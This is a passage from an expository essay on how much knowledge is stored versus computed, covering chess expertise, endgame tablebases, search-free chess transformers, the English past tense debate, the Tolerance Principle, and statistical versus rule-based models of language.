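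Skill helps players remember random positions more than Chase and Simon's study of three players suggested. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill*, collected 13 experiments, and in 12 of them the strongest group remembered more than the weakest. The advantage was about one piece for every 400 points of Elo rating, compared with five pieces on real positions. (A player rated 400 points higher than an opponent should score about 91%.) Chunking theory, unlike a theory based only on understanding the position as a whole, predicts this small advantage, because a few familiar groups of pieces appear by chance on a scrambled board.

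Experts in other fields show a similar pattern. Computer programmers remember real programs much better than novices do, but scrambling the programs removes most of the advantage. Sala and Gobet (2016) combined studies from several fields and found a moderate correlation between expertise and memory for random material (*Experts' memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise*).

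### How far ahead experts look

Holding argued that chess skill depends mainly on search (working out what could happen after each move), guided by general knowledge. In an experiment with partly random positions, he and Robert Reynolds found that stronger players chose better moves than weaker players but remembered the positions no better.

In *Pattern Recognition Makes Search Possible*, Gobet and Simon (1998) replied that players also recognise patterns in the positions they imagine while searching, so an unfamiliar position may lead to familiar ones a few moves later. They accepted that strong players search slightly deeper on average. Their reply is plausible, but it means a recall test on the position where the search begins can't settle the dispute.

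Players who specialise in particular openings provide better evidence that stored patterns affect play. *Measuring Chess Experts' Single-Use Sequence Knowledge* describes work by Bilalić and colleagues, who found that specialists recalled positions and solved problems much better in their own openings than in others. The difference was about one standard deviation in skill, enough to reduce a grandmaster to the level of a master. General skill at searching would not depend on the opening in this way.

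Van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023), in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, measured search in a game simpler than chess, in which players try to get four pieces in a row on a 4-by-9 board. They fitted a computer model to each person's moves. The model scores a position by adding up weighted counts of simple features, explores the most promising continuations, and sometimes overlooks a feature. It correctly predicted 41% of moves it had not been fitted to.

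Thirty people then practised for five sessions and gained about 90 Elo points. According to the model, 36 of these points came from deeper planning and 46 from overlooking fewer features, while the feature weights did not improve. The 1,000 users of a mobile version also planned more deeply with practice, but their weights improved too, from a lower starting point.

A few simple features were enough to model these players, so they had little need for a large library of patterns. Van Opheusden and colleagues expect expertise in chess to depend more on knowledge of particular features. They also found that experts in their study were better at reconstructing the features that mattered. This may have let them evaluate positions faster and so search deeper, in which case knowing patterns aids search instead of replacing it.

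### Tables of perfect play

For positions with few pieces, computers use complete tables of answers, called tablebases, instead of patterns and search. They build these tables backwards, first marking every checkmate, then every position from which a player can force checkmate in one move, and so on. Positions left unmarked at the end are draws. Captures lead to positions with fewer pieces, so the tables for those positions have to be finished first.

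Gomboc, Shelton and colleagues report in *Comparing Lossless Compression Methods for Chess Endgame Data* that the full set of endgame tables for up to seven pieces, including kings and pawns, takes up 17 tebibytes (about 19 trillion bytes) in the compressed Syzygy format. That is about a third of a bit for each of the roughly 420 trillion seven-piece positions. A program of a few kilobytes could generate all the tables, given enough time and working memory.

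*Op1*, an announcement by the chess website Lichess, describes a partial table for eight-piece positions. It covers positions in which at least one white pawn and one black pawn block each other's path to promotion. These make up about half of the eight-piece endings that arise in practice but only 1.3% of all legal eight-piece positions. The table takes up 63 TiB, and Lichess says it does not expect the full set soon. The forum post *disk-based 8-piece TB generator*, about software for generating eight-piece tables, estimates that the largest files would take about 5 terabytes each.

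Gomboc and colleagues tried to compress the tables for three to five pieces into general-purpose logical forms, one of them a list of rules. They wrote each five-piece position as 31 bits, with six for each piece's square and one for the side to move. Each rule fixes some of the bits and gives the outcome for every position that matches them. The list is exact, so it resembles a collection of heuristics without exceptions.

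| Format | Size for 3–5 pieces (MiB) | Growth from 4 to 5 pieces |
|---|---|---|
| Plain table | 113,121 | 235-fold |
| Decision graphs | 1,377 | about 305-fold |
| Decision diagrams | 786 | about 290-fold |
| List of rules | 637 | about 317-fold |
| Syzygy, outcomes only | 378 | about 314-fold |

The rules are 178 times shorter than the plain table, but much of that saving comes from wasted space in the table. The table uses four bits for every combination of 31 bits, and over 90% of these combinations are impossible positions or duplicates. Removing them and storing each remaining position's outcome, one of five, in log₂ 5 ≈ 2.3 bits would shrink the table to about 6,500 MiB or less. The rules are at most about ten times shorter than this smaller table.

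The growth from four to five pieces is more informative. Every compressed format grew slightly faster than the table itself, whereas in modular addition the number of frequencies grew only with the logarithm of the table's size. One would expect the faster growth if the formats were finding many small regularities and no general rule, but Gomboc and colleagues also minimised the five-piece rules less thoroughly, which could account for some of it.

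Syzygy is the most compact format partly because it does some calculation at each lookup. When captures are possible, it searches them, so the table doesn't always need to store the true outcome. A lookup takes about 13 times as long as in the plain table.

All these formats reproduce every outcome exactly. A neural network that made some mistakes might be much shorter, but perfect play would still require a list of corrections.

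### Playing without search

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested how well a network that does not search explicitly can imitate a chess program that does. They took 10 million games from Lichess and had Stockfish 16, a leading chess program, estimate the chance of winning after each legal move in every position, which produced 15 billion estimates. Their largest transformer, with 270 million parameters, learned to predict these estimates. To play, it scores each legal move and plays the one with the highest score.

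The transformer reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, but only 2299 against other programs. In a tournament between programs, it finished about 400 points behind the version of Stockfish that supplied its training data. It solved 95.4% of a set of puzzles, compared with 99.8% for Stockfish. It also couldn't recognise a draw by repetition without a workaround, because its input didn't include earlier moves.

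Only 1.3% of the puzzle positions had appeared in training, so the transformer cannot have memorised most of the answers. Ruoss and colleagues infer that it learned an approximation of Stockfish's method for evaluating positions. It could still be using a large collection of rules about parts of boards. It could also be doing some look-ahead inside the network, even though it has no explicit search.

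Later networks have shown other strengths. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes one with about 240 million parameters that finds the only drawing move in a "fortress", a position in which the weaker side can hold out indefinitely. Search handles fortresses poorly because looking further ahead never reaches a decisive result, but a network can recognize one at once from a stored pattern. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) uses tests on unfamiliar kinds of position to argue that such networks can combine what they have learned in new ways, which a simple lookup table could not do.

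### What AlphaZero learned from the rules

Ruoss and colleagues trained their model on human games and Stockfish's evaluations. DeepMind's AlphaZero started with only the rules and learned by playing against itself. The version of AlphaZero that Ruoss and colleagues tested had 27.6 million parameters and had trained on 44 million games. Given a position, it estimates which moves are promising and who is likely to win.

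The rules were the only information about chess that went into AlphaZero's parameters. The training program and its random seed would be enough to reproduce the parameters, so their Kolmogorov complexity is small. Unlike a list of capitals, AlphaZero's knowledge is the stored result of a very long calculation.

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for concepts in AlphaZero that human players might not know. They extracted candidate concepts from the network and chose positions that illustrated them. Four top grandmasters studied these positions and became better at solving others of the same kind. At least some of AlphaZero's knowledge therefore consists of concepts that an expert can learn from examples. However, the study involved only four players, and AlphaZero could have a few teachable concepts and still rely on a great many narrow rules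 that nobody could usefully teach.

### Storing answers or working them out

With unlimited time, a chess player needs no stored patterns, because the short program described at the start plays perfectly. The need for them must therefore come from limits on computation. The tournament by Ruoss and colleagues shows how far search can replace storage. AlphaZero was rated 1992 when it relied on its estimates of who would win, without search. With 400 simulated continuations per move, it reached 2470, 171 points above the largest transformer, which had about ten times as many parameters. The comparison is imperfect because the two systems were trained differently and only AlphaZero could see the earlier moves.

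The transformer runs about 30 times per move, once for each legal move, while AlphaZero runs its smaller network about 400 times. Multiplying runs by parameters gives about 8 billion for the transformer and 11 billion for AlphaZero, so total computation may not explain the difference. If this rough count is fair, AlphaZero's advantage comes largely from using its computation in sequence, so that each step can build on earlier results. Like Othello-GPT, the transformer can do this only for as many steps as it has layers, so it has to store more instead.

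A fast player might need a smaller library than a grandmaster's or a transformer's, because every size given here is only an upper bound. People fail to exploit mirror symmetry, which shows that at least one of these libraries is larger than necessary. But decades of work on chess programs have not produced a short formula that evaluates positions well without search. Even for five-piece endings, which are fully solved, the most compact exact format that Gomboc and colleagues tested needs hundreds of megabytes and a small search.

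## The English past tense

Most English verbs form the past tense by a simple rule, but the past tense of "go" is "went", which can only be memorized. The past tense is therefore a convenient small example of a rule with exceptions. Researchers have argued since the 1980s about whether English speakers use the rule, a store of examples, or both.

### One rule and about 180 exceptions

The regular past tense adds -ed, which has three pronunciations, depending on the last sound of the verb (Kirov and Cotterell 2018, *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory*). After t or d, the ending is a separate syllable, as in "patted". After other voiceless consonants (those made without vibrating the vocal cords), it sounds like t, as in "sacked". After all other sounds, it sounds like d, as in "sagged" and "showed".

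In *On Language and Connectionism*, Pinker and Prince count about 180 irregular verbs, including the ten most common verbs in English. A few, like "go", are unlike any other verb, but many belong to families. "Sing", "ring" and "spring" become "sang", "rang" and "sprang", while "cling", "sting" and "swing" become "clung", "stung" and "swung". About 25 verbs, such as "hit" and "cut", don't change. Knowing the families isn't enough to predict the past tense, because "blow", "grow" and "throw" belong to one family, but "flow" and "glow" are regular.

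### A network without explicit rules

Children often use common irregular verbs correctly at first, then start saying "goed" or "wented", and later return to the correct forms. They also add -ed to invented verbs. Many psychologists took this as evidence that children learn a rule. Rumelhart and McClelland tried to reproduce this behaviour in a network with no explicit rule (*On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs*, 1986).

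The network had 460 input units and 460 output units, most of which represented features of three neighbouring sounds, such as a vowel between two nasal consonants. Rumelhart and McClelland first trained it on ten very common verbs, eight of them irregular, for ten rounds. They then added 410 less common verbs, 334 of them regular, and trained it for another 190 rounds. For about the first 20 of these, it favoured regularised forms such as "gived" over the correct past tenses of the common irregular verbs, much as children do. By the end it made almost no errors on the 420 verbs.

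They also tested the network on 86 verbs that were not in its training data. It produced "wept" for "weep" and "clung" for "cling", although "weeped" and "clinged" were also among its responses. For 60 of the 72 regular verbs, the correct form was among its strong responses, and for 48 it was the only strong response. Its errors included "membled" for "mail", and it gave no strong response to "jump" or "pump".

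In a long 1988 critique, Pinker and Prince judged 24 failures on 72 regular verbs far too many, and blamed the network's design. The -ed rule applies to any verb, whatever its sounds, but the network could learn only links between particular sounds. It also couldn't give different past tenses to "ring" and "wring", which sound the same, and it could easily learn rules that no human language has, such as reversing the sounds of a word. They attributed the network's dip on irregular verbs to the sudden arrival of hundreds of mostly regular verbs in its training data, but Kirov and Cotterell cite a survey that found the ratio of regular to irregular verbs in speech to children stays constant.

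### Two systems or one

Pinker and Prince proposed that people have both a rule and a memory for exceptions, a theory later called words-and-rules. The rule can add -ed to any verb, but if memory supplies an irregular form, that form blocks the rule. The memory is associative, so similar verbs reinforce each other, and people sometimes extend their pattern to a new verb. The theory predicts that how often people hear a form matters for irregular verbs but not for regular ones. Pinker and Prince note that "forwent" sounds odd even to people who are comfortable with "forgo", whereas the past tense of a rare regular verb sounds no stranger than the verb itself.

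Rumelhart and McClelland held that a single network can handle both regular and irregular verbs, and McClelland and Patterson defended this view again in 2002. Many irregular verbs partly follow the regular pattern, which supports their view. "Felt", "slept" and "caught" all end in t, and most irregular verbs keep at least their first consonant. A single network can produce these forms using what it has learned from regular verbs, while a separate memory for irregular verbs would have to store the shared patterns again. Prince and Pinker (1988) objected in a letter that networks general enough to learn anything explain nothing without the rules they happen to implement.

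Seidenberg and Plaut (2012) looked back on the debate after 25 years and found it unclear who had won.

### Newer networks and invented verbs

Kirov and Cotterell showed that neural networks can avoid the poor accuracy of the 1986 network. They trained a more modern network on 80% of a list of 4,039 verbs, 168 of them irregular. It reads the sounds of a verb one at a time and writes out the past tense. It got 99.8% of the training verbs right, along with 98.9% of unseen regular verbs and 28.6% of unseen irregular ones. Its errors on unseen irregular verbs were regularised forms such as "throwed", which a person who had never heard the past tense would probably also produce. Kirov and Cotterell could not tell whether the network used one mechanism or two.

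Invented verbs are a better test of whether a network forms the past tense as people do. *Are we there yet?* (Corkery, Matusevych and Goldwater, 2019) trained 20 networks of the same design from different random starting points and compared their answers for verbs such as "scride" with those of human volunteers. For regular forms, the correlation ranged from 0.15 to 0.56 across the networks, so a single network's result is weak evidence about the design. An older program by Adam Albright and Bruce Hayes fitted the human data best on six of eight measures.

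That program learns many explicit rules, some broad and some narrow, and scores each by how reliably it works on known verbs. Albright and Hayes found that even for regular forms, people's answers depended on how reliably similar verbs follow the regular pattern. This counts against the idea that people apply one rule to every regular verb, and suggests that they store more than they need.

Studies of Spanish have also found that networks generalise differently from people. In *poner* ("to put"), *pongo* ("I put") shares an irregular stem with all the present subjunctive forms, such as *ponga*, while *pones* and *pone* use the regular stem. Nothing about sound or meaning explains this grouping. *Transformers over-extend what humans underlearn* (2025) found that transformers apply the pattern more widely than people do. *Character-aware Transformers Learn an Irregular Morphological Pattern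 Yet None Generalize Like Humans* (2026) tested several designs and found none that generalised as people do.

### Analogy in language models

A speaker can also form a new word by analogy, copying the pattern of the most similar words they remember. *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models* (Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues, 2024) tests whether GPT-J does this when it turns adjectives into nouns. Adjectives in -able usually take -ity ("availability") and those in -ish take -ness ("selfishness"), but those in -ive and -ous vary between the two.

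The researchers fitted two kinds of model to the words in GPT-J's training data. One was Albright and Hayes's rule learner. The other was an analogy model, which stores every example and chooses the ending whose examples have the greatest total similarity to the new word. Both kinds predicted GPT-J's choices equally well for invented adjectives in -able and -ish. For -ous, the best analogy model matched 70.3% of choices and the best rule model 65.7%. For -ive, the figures were 68.8% and 66.2%, and the difference was not statistically significant.

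GPT-J also preferred the correct noun more strongly when that noun was common in its training data, even for endings that almost always take -ness. A pure rule would treat common and rare words alike, so Hofmann and colleagues concluded that GPT-J uses no rule for any of these endings. The result shows that GPT-J stores individual words, but it could also have a rule. The effect of frequency was smallest where the pattern was most regular.

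People seem to use analogy differently from GPT-J and GPT-4. People's choices best fit an analogy model that counted each known word once, however common it was, whereas the two GPT models gave more weight to common words. On adjectives ending in -ive and -ous, GPT-4's choices matched people's even less often than GPT-J's did.

An analogy model of this kind consists of a short formula and the entire list of examples. If GPT-J works this way, its solution is much longer than a rule with a list of exceptions.

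### How many exceptions a rule can have

In 2016 the linguist Charles Yang proposed a limit on exceptions called the Tolerance Principle. It says that learners will extend a rule to new words if, among the N words they know that it should cover, the number of exceptions e satisfies

e ≤ N / ln N.

For N = 1,000, the natural logarithm is about 6.9, so the limit is about 145 exceptions. Above the limit, learners memorise each word separately. Only the number of different words matters, not how often each one occurs.

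*Deriving dynamical systems for language based on the Tolerance Principle* (2022) describes the principle as a conjecture that children choose whichever method gives them a word faster on average. Yang assumes that a speaker checks the exceptions before applying the rule. If the speaker checks them one at a time, starting with the most common, they have to go through all of them before forming the past tense of a regular verb.

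If the frequencies of 1,000 verbs follow Zipf's law and there is no rule, finding a verb in the full list takes about 134 steps on average. With a rule and 100 exceptions that make up a tenth of uses, the average is about 92 steps. With 200 exceptions that make up a fifth of uses, it is about 167, so memorising every verb is faster. The two methods take equally long at about 150 exceptions, close to the 145 the formula gives.

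The best evidence for the principle comes from infants. *Tolerance Principle and Small Language Model Learning* (Friedman, Harnad and Shi, 2026) describes an experiment in which 14-month-olds heard 16 sentences, some of which followed a word-order rule. For 16 sentences, the principle sets a limit of 5.77 exceptions. The infants learned the rule when there were five exceptions but not when there were six.

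In one experiment with an artificial language, children aged five to seven followed the principle, but adults used each form about as often as they had heard it. Friedman and colleagues trained small language models on a similar word-order rule. The models often learned the rule even when it had more exceptions than the principle allows, and their accuracy did not drop sharply at the limit. They needed about 2,000 sentences to learn anything, so they may learn differently from infants.

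Another difficulty is deciding which words a rule covers. Pinker and Prince discuss 11 irregular verbs that end in -ing, and seven change to -ung. The other four are exceptions, just within the limit of 4.6, so people should extend the -ung pattern to new verbs. If we add the regular verbs "ding", "ping", "zing" and "wing", there are eight exceptions, which is over the new limit of 5.5, so people should not extend it.

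The principle's prediction also depends on which verbs a child knows. The 420 verbs in the 1986 experiment include 84 irregular ones, but the principle allows only 69 exceptions. A child who knew exactly these verbs should have no -ed rule. Preschool children say "goed", so they do have the rule. They must either know a different mix of verbs or accept more exceptions than the principle allows.

When no rule covers enough words, a learner can look for narrower rules. According to *The Greedy and Recursive Search for Morphological Productivity* (2021), none of the five German plural endings covers enough nouns for a learner to treat the rest as exceptions, so the learner divides nouns by gender and sound and looks for a rule within each group.

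### Three descriptions of the same verbs

The Tolerance Principle minimises search time, while the minimum description length principle minimises the length of a description in bits. Corkery and colleagues used a list of 4,253 verbs, 218 of them irregular by a slightly broader count than Pinker and Prince's. Suppose we already have the verbs and need to describe only their past tenses. If English has about 40 sounds, each takes about 5.3 bits to specify. As a rough guess, past tenses average six sounds overall and irregular ones four.

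A full table lists every past tense. A shorter description gives the -ed rule and lists only the irregular verbs with their past tenses. A third description adds 20 patterns of 30 bits each, such as the change from "sing" to "sang". If these patterns cover 150 of the irregular verbs, only 68 past tenses have to be written out in full.

| Description | Rule and patterns (bits) | Which verbs are irregular (bits) | Past tenses (bits) | Total (bits) |
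|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full table | 0 | 0 | 136,000 | 136,000 |
| Rule and list | 300 | 1,240 | 4,640 | 6,180 |
| Rule, patterns and list | 900 | 1,240 | 2,410 | 4,550 |

The guesses could be quite wrong without changing the ranking of the descriptions. The rule makes the description about 22 times shorter, and the patterns remove about another quarter. A pattern saves about 17 bits for each verb it covers, so it is worth including once two verbs share it. The shortest of these descriptions has one broad rule, many narrow ones and a list. The broad rule saves us from listing the regular verbs, and the list covers the verbs that the rules get wrong.

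The rule alone gets 95% of the verbs right, but a much smaller share of the past tenses people say, because the most common verbs are irregular.

*Evolution of grammatical forms* (2023) also considers minimising the memory needed for rules and exceptions. If the sizes of verb groups fall off exponentially, the best number of rules grows with the logarithm of the number of verbs. The number of exceptions levels off far below Yang's limit. A language optimised for storage would therefore have fewer exceptions than one optimised only for fast search.

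### Why irregular verbs survive

English has kept its irregular verbs partly because people use them often. A child can learn "went" only by hearing it, and a speaker who doesn't know a verb's irregular past tense will probably add -ed. Pinker and Prince note that irregular verbs tend to become regular as they become rarer. Hofmann and colleagues give "writhe", "flay" and "spew" as examples of rare verbs that were once irregular, while the common verbs "say", "take" and "come" still are. *When Irregularity Helps* (2026) describes the canonical irregular verbs in Japanese as a small group that includes the words for "do" and "come".

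Frequency doesn't explain every case, since most irregular verbs are only moderately common and some are rare. Pinker and Prince suggest that families help these verbs survive by making them easier to remember. A family can also gain new members, such as "knelt", which first appeared in the nineteenth century.

Each generation has to learn the exceptions again, so English is unlikely to accumulate many rare irregular verbs. A list of capitals doesn't get shorter this way, because the capital of Burkina Faso will still be called Ouagadougou even if someone who has never heard the name guesses wrong.

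## Predicting text: statistical and explanatory models of language

The past tense is a small part of English grammar, and speaking English takes much more than grammar. Linguists disagree about how much of a language follows from general rules. Some believe that every language rests on a short system of grammar, and that slips of the tongue, changes of mind and other accidents of use obscure it. Others believe that a language consists mostly of particular patterns, with general rules covering only part of it.

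### Chomsky's case

Noam Chomsky has defended the first view since the 1950s. He separates competence, what speakers know about their language, from performance, what they say. A theory of grammar describes competence, so it doesn't have to predict what anyone will say next.

Chomsky also expects the theory to be short. In 1981 he proposed that all languages share a switch for leaving out subject pronouns. It is on in Spanish, where people say "Tengo hambre" (literally "have hunger"), and off in English, where they say "I'm hungry". If a few dozen such switches account for all the differences between grammars, a child needs only a few dozen bits of information to learn a grammar. A complete description of the grammar would also have to include the system that contains the switches, which Chomsky thinks people are born with.

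His early objection to statistics was to models that predict each word from the few words before it. English speakers say "I never, ever, ever fiddle with electrical equipment" but "She never, ever, ever fiddles with it". A model that looks back a fixed number of words can't choose between "fiddle" and "fiddles" if enough "evers" separate the verb from its subject, while a grammar needs only the rule that the two agree. Even a model that looks back just two words needs 10¹⁵ probabilities for a vocabulary of 100,000 words.

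At a 2011 MIT symposium, Steven Pinker asked Chomsky about the growing use of statistics in studying language. According to the transcript in Language Log's *Keynote Panel*, Chomsky replied that the successes he knew of combined statistics with known properties of language. His example was finding words in a stream of speech. In 1955 he had assumed that the next sound becomes hard to predict at the end of a word, so a learner could find word boundaries by tracking probabilities. Charles Yang later showed that in English this method mostly finds syllables. It works much better if the learner also assumes each word has one main stress.

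Chomsky said that without such knowledge, statistical models succeed only at "approximating unanalyzed data", and that he knew of no other science that counted this as success. He argued that someone who filmed enough swarming bees could predict the next swarm better than bee scientists can, and that someone who filmed the leaves outside his window could predict their movements better than any physicist.

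### Norvig's reply

In *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning*, Peter Norvig accepted that word chains cannot describe all of English. But a grammar can have probabilities too. It can give each sentence a tree that links a verb to its subject at any distance, with probabilities that reflect how common different trees and words are.

Even simple word-chain models learn more grammar than Chomsky expected. In 1957 he pointed out that "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is grammatical and the same words in reverse order are not, although English speakers had presumably never heard or read either. Fernando Pereira trained a simple statistical model with word categories on newspaper text, and it rated the first sentence 200,000 times more probable than the second. Norvig trained an even simpler model, without categories, on books published before 1955, and it still rated the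 first sentence about 10,000 times more probable.

His main complaint is that short theories don't fit the facts. Dictionaries list "quake" as a verb that takes no object, but "It quaked her bowels" occurs in real English. If a grammar can only classify sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical, linguists have to treat this one as an error or change the rules, which often lets in many sentences that nobody would say. A probabilistic model can give the sentence a low probability instead. English speakers also sometimes drop subject pronouns, as in "Can't complain", so a single on-off switch for whether a language allows this is too simple.

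Adding an exception to a rule can make it less accurate, as Norvig found with the spelling rule "I before E, except after C". In a trillion words of English, "I before E" gives the right order 79% of the time. Adding "except after C" lowers this to 75%, because words such as "science" and "society" are more common than words such as "receive". Norvig suggests that a table of all four-letter sequences could be far more accurate, but that real insight would require a model of sounds, syllables and the languages that words came from. Such a model might also be shorter than the table, so the failure of a simple rule doesn't show that the task requires a long list.

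### Memorised phrases

Two years before the symposium, Halevy, Norvig and Pereira suggested in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* that language might never have a theory as elegant as those of physics. They advised engineers to accept this and use more data. Early translation programs relied on elaborate rules that connected the grammar and meaning of two languages. By 2009, statistical systems consisted mostly of huge tables of phrases and their translations. Their builders added general rules only where these worked better than memorised phrases, as they did for dates and numbers.

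Translation and speech recognition also used n-grams, sequences of n consecutive words. In 2006 Google released counts of n-grams up to five words long, taken from a trillion words of web text. Halevy and colleagues reported that simple models with a lot of data always beat more elaborate models with less.

They explained this by the long tail of rare phrases. Each one contributes almost nothing to a model's accuracy, but together they make up much of what people write, so a model loses a lot if it leaves them all out or replaces them with a few general categories. Halevy and colleagues concluded that throwing away rare events is almost always a mistake. They also argued that people care about only a finite number of distinctions, so for many tasks a billion or so examples come close to covering everything that matters.

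These results show that memorised phrases beat the rules people had managed to write by 2009, but they leave open whether better rules were possible. Neural networks have since replaced phrase tables in translation, which suggests that the tables missed regularities that a better learner could find.

### Constructions and the size of a grammar

Some linguists also treat stored patterns as central but think many of them are abstract. In construction grammar, which Adele Goldberg helped to develop, a language consists of constructions, each pairing a form with a meaning. "She hammered the metal flat" uses the resultative construction, in which someone causes a thing to end up in a certain state. The pattern as a whole supplies this meaning, so we can understand "He danced his shoes threadbare" even though "dance" doesn't normally take an object like "his shoes".

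Peter Culicover and Ray Jackendoff have studied constructions such as "The more you read, the less you know", whose form doesn't follow from the ordinary rules for English clauses. Jackendoff also estimated that the average adult understands about 25,000 idioms. If each needs its own entry, idioms alone make a long list. But a construction with open slots covers many sentences, so a grammar made of constructions can be far shorter than a table of phrases.

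Boleda (2025) argues in *LLMs as a synthesis between symbolic and distributed approaches to language* that language is both regular and messy. English speakers say "A student is crossing the street", never "A student are". But they accept both "is" and "are" after "A group of students", because the meaning of "group" interferes with the rule. A linguist could repair the rule by marking nouns that refer to several things, but many such repairs depend on word meanings, which often have no sharp boundaries.

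Halevy and colleagues mention an English grammar book of more than 1,700 pages, which they describe as informal and incomplete. At 3,000 characters a page and two bits a character after compression, the book comes to about ten million bits. Much of that must be examples and explanations that a computer would not need. But the book also relies on readers already understanding English, and even a complete grammar would not explain why people call an important football match "the big game" rather than "the large game".

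### What a speaker has to learn

*Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition* (Mollica and Piantadosi, 2019) estimates how many bits an English speaker learns about the language, assuming a vocabulary of 40,000 words and idioms.

| What the speaker learns | Lower bound (bits) | Best guess (bits) | Upper bound (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech sounds | 375 | 750 | 1,500 |
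| Forms of words | 200,000 | 400,000 | 640,000 |
| Meanings of words | 553,809 | 12,000,000 | 40,000,000 |
| Frequencies of words | 40,000 | 80,000 | 120,000 |
| Syntax | 134 | 697 | 1,394 |
| Total | 794,318 | 12,481,447 | 40,762,894 |

Word meanings account for 96% of the best guess. Mollica and Piantadosi treated each meaning as a region in a 300-dimensional space and estimated that locating it takes about one bit per dimension. For the lower bound, they assumed that people are born with all 40,000 concepts and only have to learn which word goes with which concept.

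For syntax, they counted the ways of grouping a sentence's words into nested pairs. A three-word sentence has two groupings. "Bill met John" groups the last two words and "Jill's sister cried" the first two, so choosing the right grouping takes one bit. An 11-word sentence has 16,796 groupings, so choosing one takes 14 bits. These bits added up to 697 for 111 textbook sentences chosen to cover the interesting structures of English.

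This is probably too low for a usable grammar. A list of 697 bits could give the groupings of those 111 sentences, but it wouldn't help with a new sentence. A speaker also has to know how individual words behave, such as whether a verb takes an object. Even one bit of such knowledge per word comes to 40,000 bits, nearly 60 times the estimate for syntax. The estimate for meanings is no more certain, and *How much information is in a language?*, a blog post about the paper, calls the assumptions unconvincing. Still, the lower bound for meanings is about 14 times those 40,000 bits. If these estimates are even roughly right, the grammar of English is short, and most of what a speaker has to know is about individual words.

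Mollica and Piantadosi's total is surprisingly small given Norvig's view that an adult speaker knows billions of facts about language. Norvig counts facts such as the preference for "the big game", while Mollica and Piantadosi left out knowledge of which words are likely to occur together, because they could not tell how much of it overlaps with other knowledge. A model that predicts text needs this information, as well as information about the subjects people write about. This may largely explain why Finzi and colleagues' rough estimate of the structure in web text, 90 billion bits, is about 7,000 times larger than Mollica and Piantadosi's total.

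### Syntax inside language models

In 2023 Steven Piantadosi argued that modern language models refute Chomsky's approach, because they learn grammar from text without built-in grammatical principles. Jordan Kodner and others replied that children learn from far less language, and that a scientific theory has to explain as well as predict. A network without built-in rules could learn either a short grammar or many separate patterns that give similar results, so neither side's argument settles how long a grammar has to be.

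Boleda's survey of research on how language models work internally describes several compact mechanisms. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small predicts "Mary". A group of attention heads finds the names, discards the one that appears twice and outputs the other. Researchers also changed the activity of one neuron in an older translation network while the network translated "the interested parties" into Spanish. The output changed from "las partes interesadas" to "los partidos interesados", with the article, noun and adjective all switching from feminine to masculine. Changing one neuron would be unlikely to switch all three if the network had separate rules for each word.

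These mechanisms are messier than written rules. When researchers switched off some of the heads that find "Mary", others partly took over. Boleda also warns that this research has concentrated on hand-picked phenomena, mostly in English, so we can't infer from it what share of a model's grammar is compact.

Another way to find out is to watch a model learn. In *Humans and transformer LMs*, Jian and Manning (2026) examined copies of GPT-2 small saved at 450 points during training. They compared verbs of giving, such as "sell", with verbs of motion, such as "walk". Both can come before "to the", but the next word should be a recipient such as "public" after a verb of giving, and a place such as "airport" after a verb of motion. If the model learned verb by verb, its predictions for individual verbs should have diverged before the two classes separated.

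The verb classes separated 50 training steps before verbs within a class began to differ. In a second comparison, between verbs such as "meet" and verbs such as "spray", both changes began at the same time. In a simple program that counted which words occurred with each verb, differences between individual verbs appeared before differences between classes. *Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of Neural Language Models* (2026) also concludes that transformers generalise from the most abstract patterns.

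In the model that Jian and Manning studied, the difference between verbs of giving and verbs of motion peaked at about step 3,000, but verbs within each class kept diverging until training ended at step 400,000. The model seems to have learned a few broad patterns quickly and then used most of its training to learn how particular words are used. One would expect this if the best description of English is a short grammar and a long list, although the experiment covers only one small model and four classes of verbs.

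Models may also understand constructions less fully than people do. *Evaluating CxG Generalisation in LLMs via Construction-Based NLI Fine Tuning* (2025) describes work by Scivetti and colleagues, who found that models interpret the resultative correctly even with unusual words. But they often failed to use word choice to resolve ambiguities that native speakers resolve easily.

### Languages that people could not learn

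Chomsky also objects that language models can learn languages that no human could, and learn them as easily as real ones. If so, their success does little to explain why human languages are the way they are. Julie Kallini and colleagues tested this claim in 2024 by training GPT-2 on altered versions of English. Some versions scrambled the words of each sentence by a fixed rule, and another placed a verb's grammatical marker exactly four words after the verb. GPT-2 learned ordinary English more efficiently than these versions.

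Later results conflict. *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) reports that GPT-2 small ended with a loss of 0.83 on natural language and 1.81 on a reversed version, though with only one training run each. In *Scaling Makes It Possible* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), fully reversed text was barely harder for GPT-2 than ordinary text. *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (2025) tested several languages and found no boundary between the real languages as a group and the impossible ones. Each language was about as easy to learn as its own altered versions.

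Jia and colleagues also tested larger models. They measured perplexity, which is 5 if a model is on average as unsure as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens. Scrambling by a fixed rule raised perplexity by 58% for GPT-2, 37% for a three-billion-parameter Llama model and 17% for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Scrambling at random raised it by 84%, 92% and 39%. Larger models therefore seem better at coping with a strange rule, but size doesn't help when there is no rule.

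The comparison is not entirely fair, because the Llama and Qwen models had already learned English from large amounts of text before Jia and colleagues trained them on the altered versions. Among the Qwen models, the gap for the fixed rule stayed at about 22% from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and fell only in the largest model.

*Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025) objects that Kallini and colleagues' ranking of impossible languages is arbitrary, because nothing measures how far each one is from a real language. Description length is one possible measure, and by it most of them are very close to English. A program that produces English needs only one more instruction to produce reversed English, and a few more lines to scramble sentences by a fixed rule. But randomly scrambling a ten-word sentence, which has about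 3.6 million possible orders, can add up to 22 bits that no model could predict.

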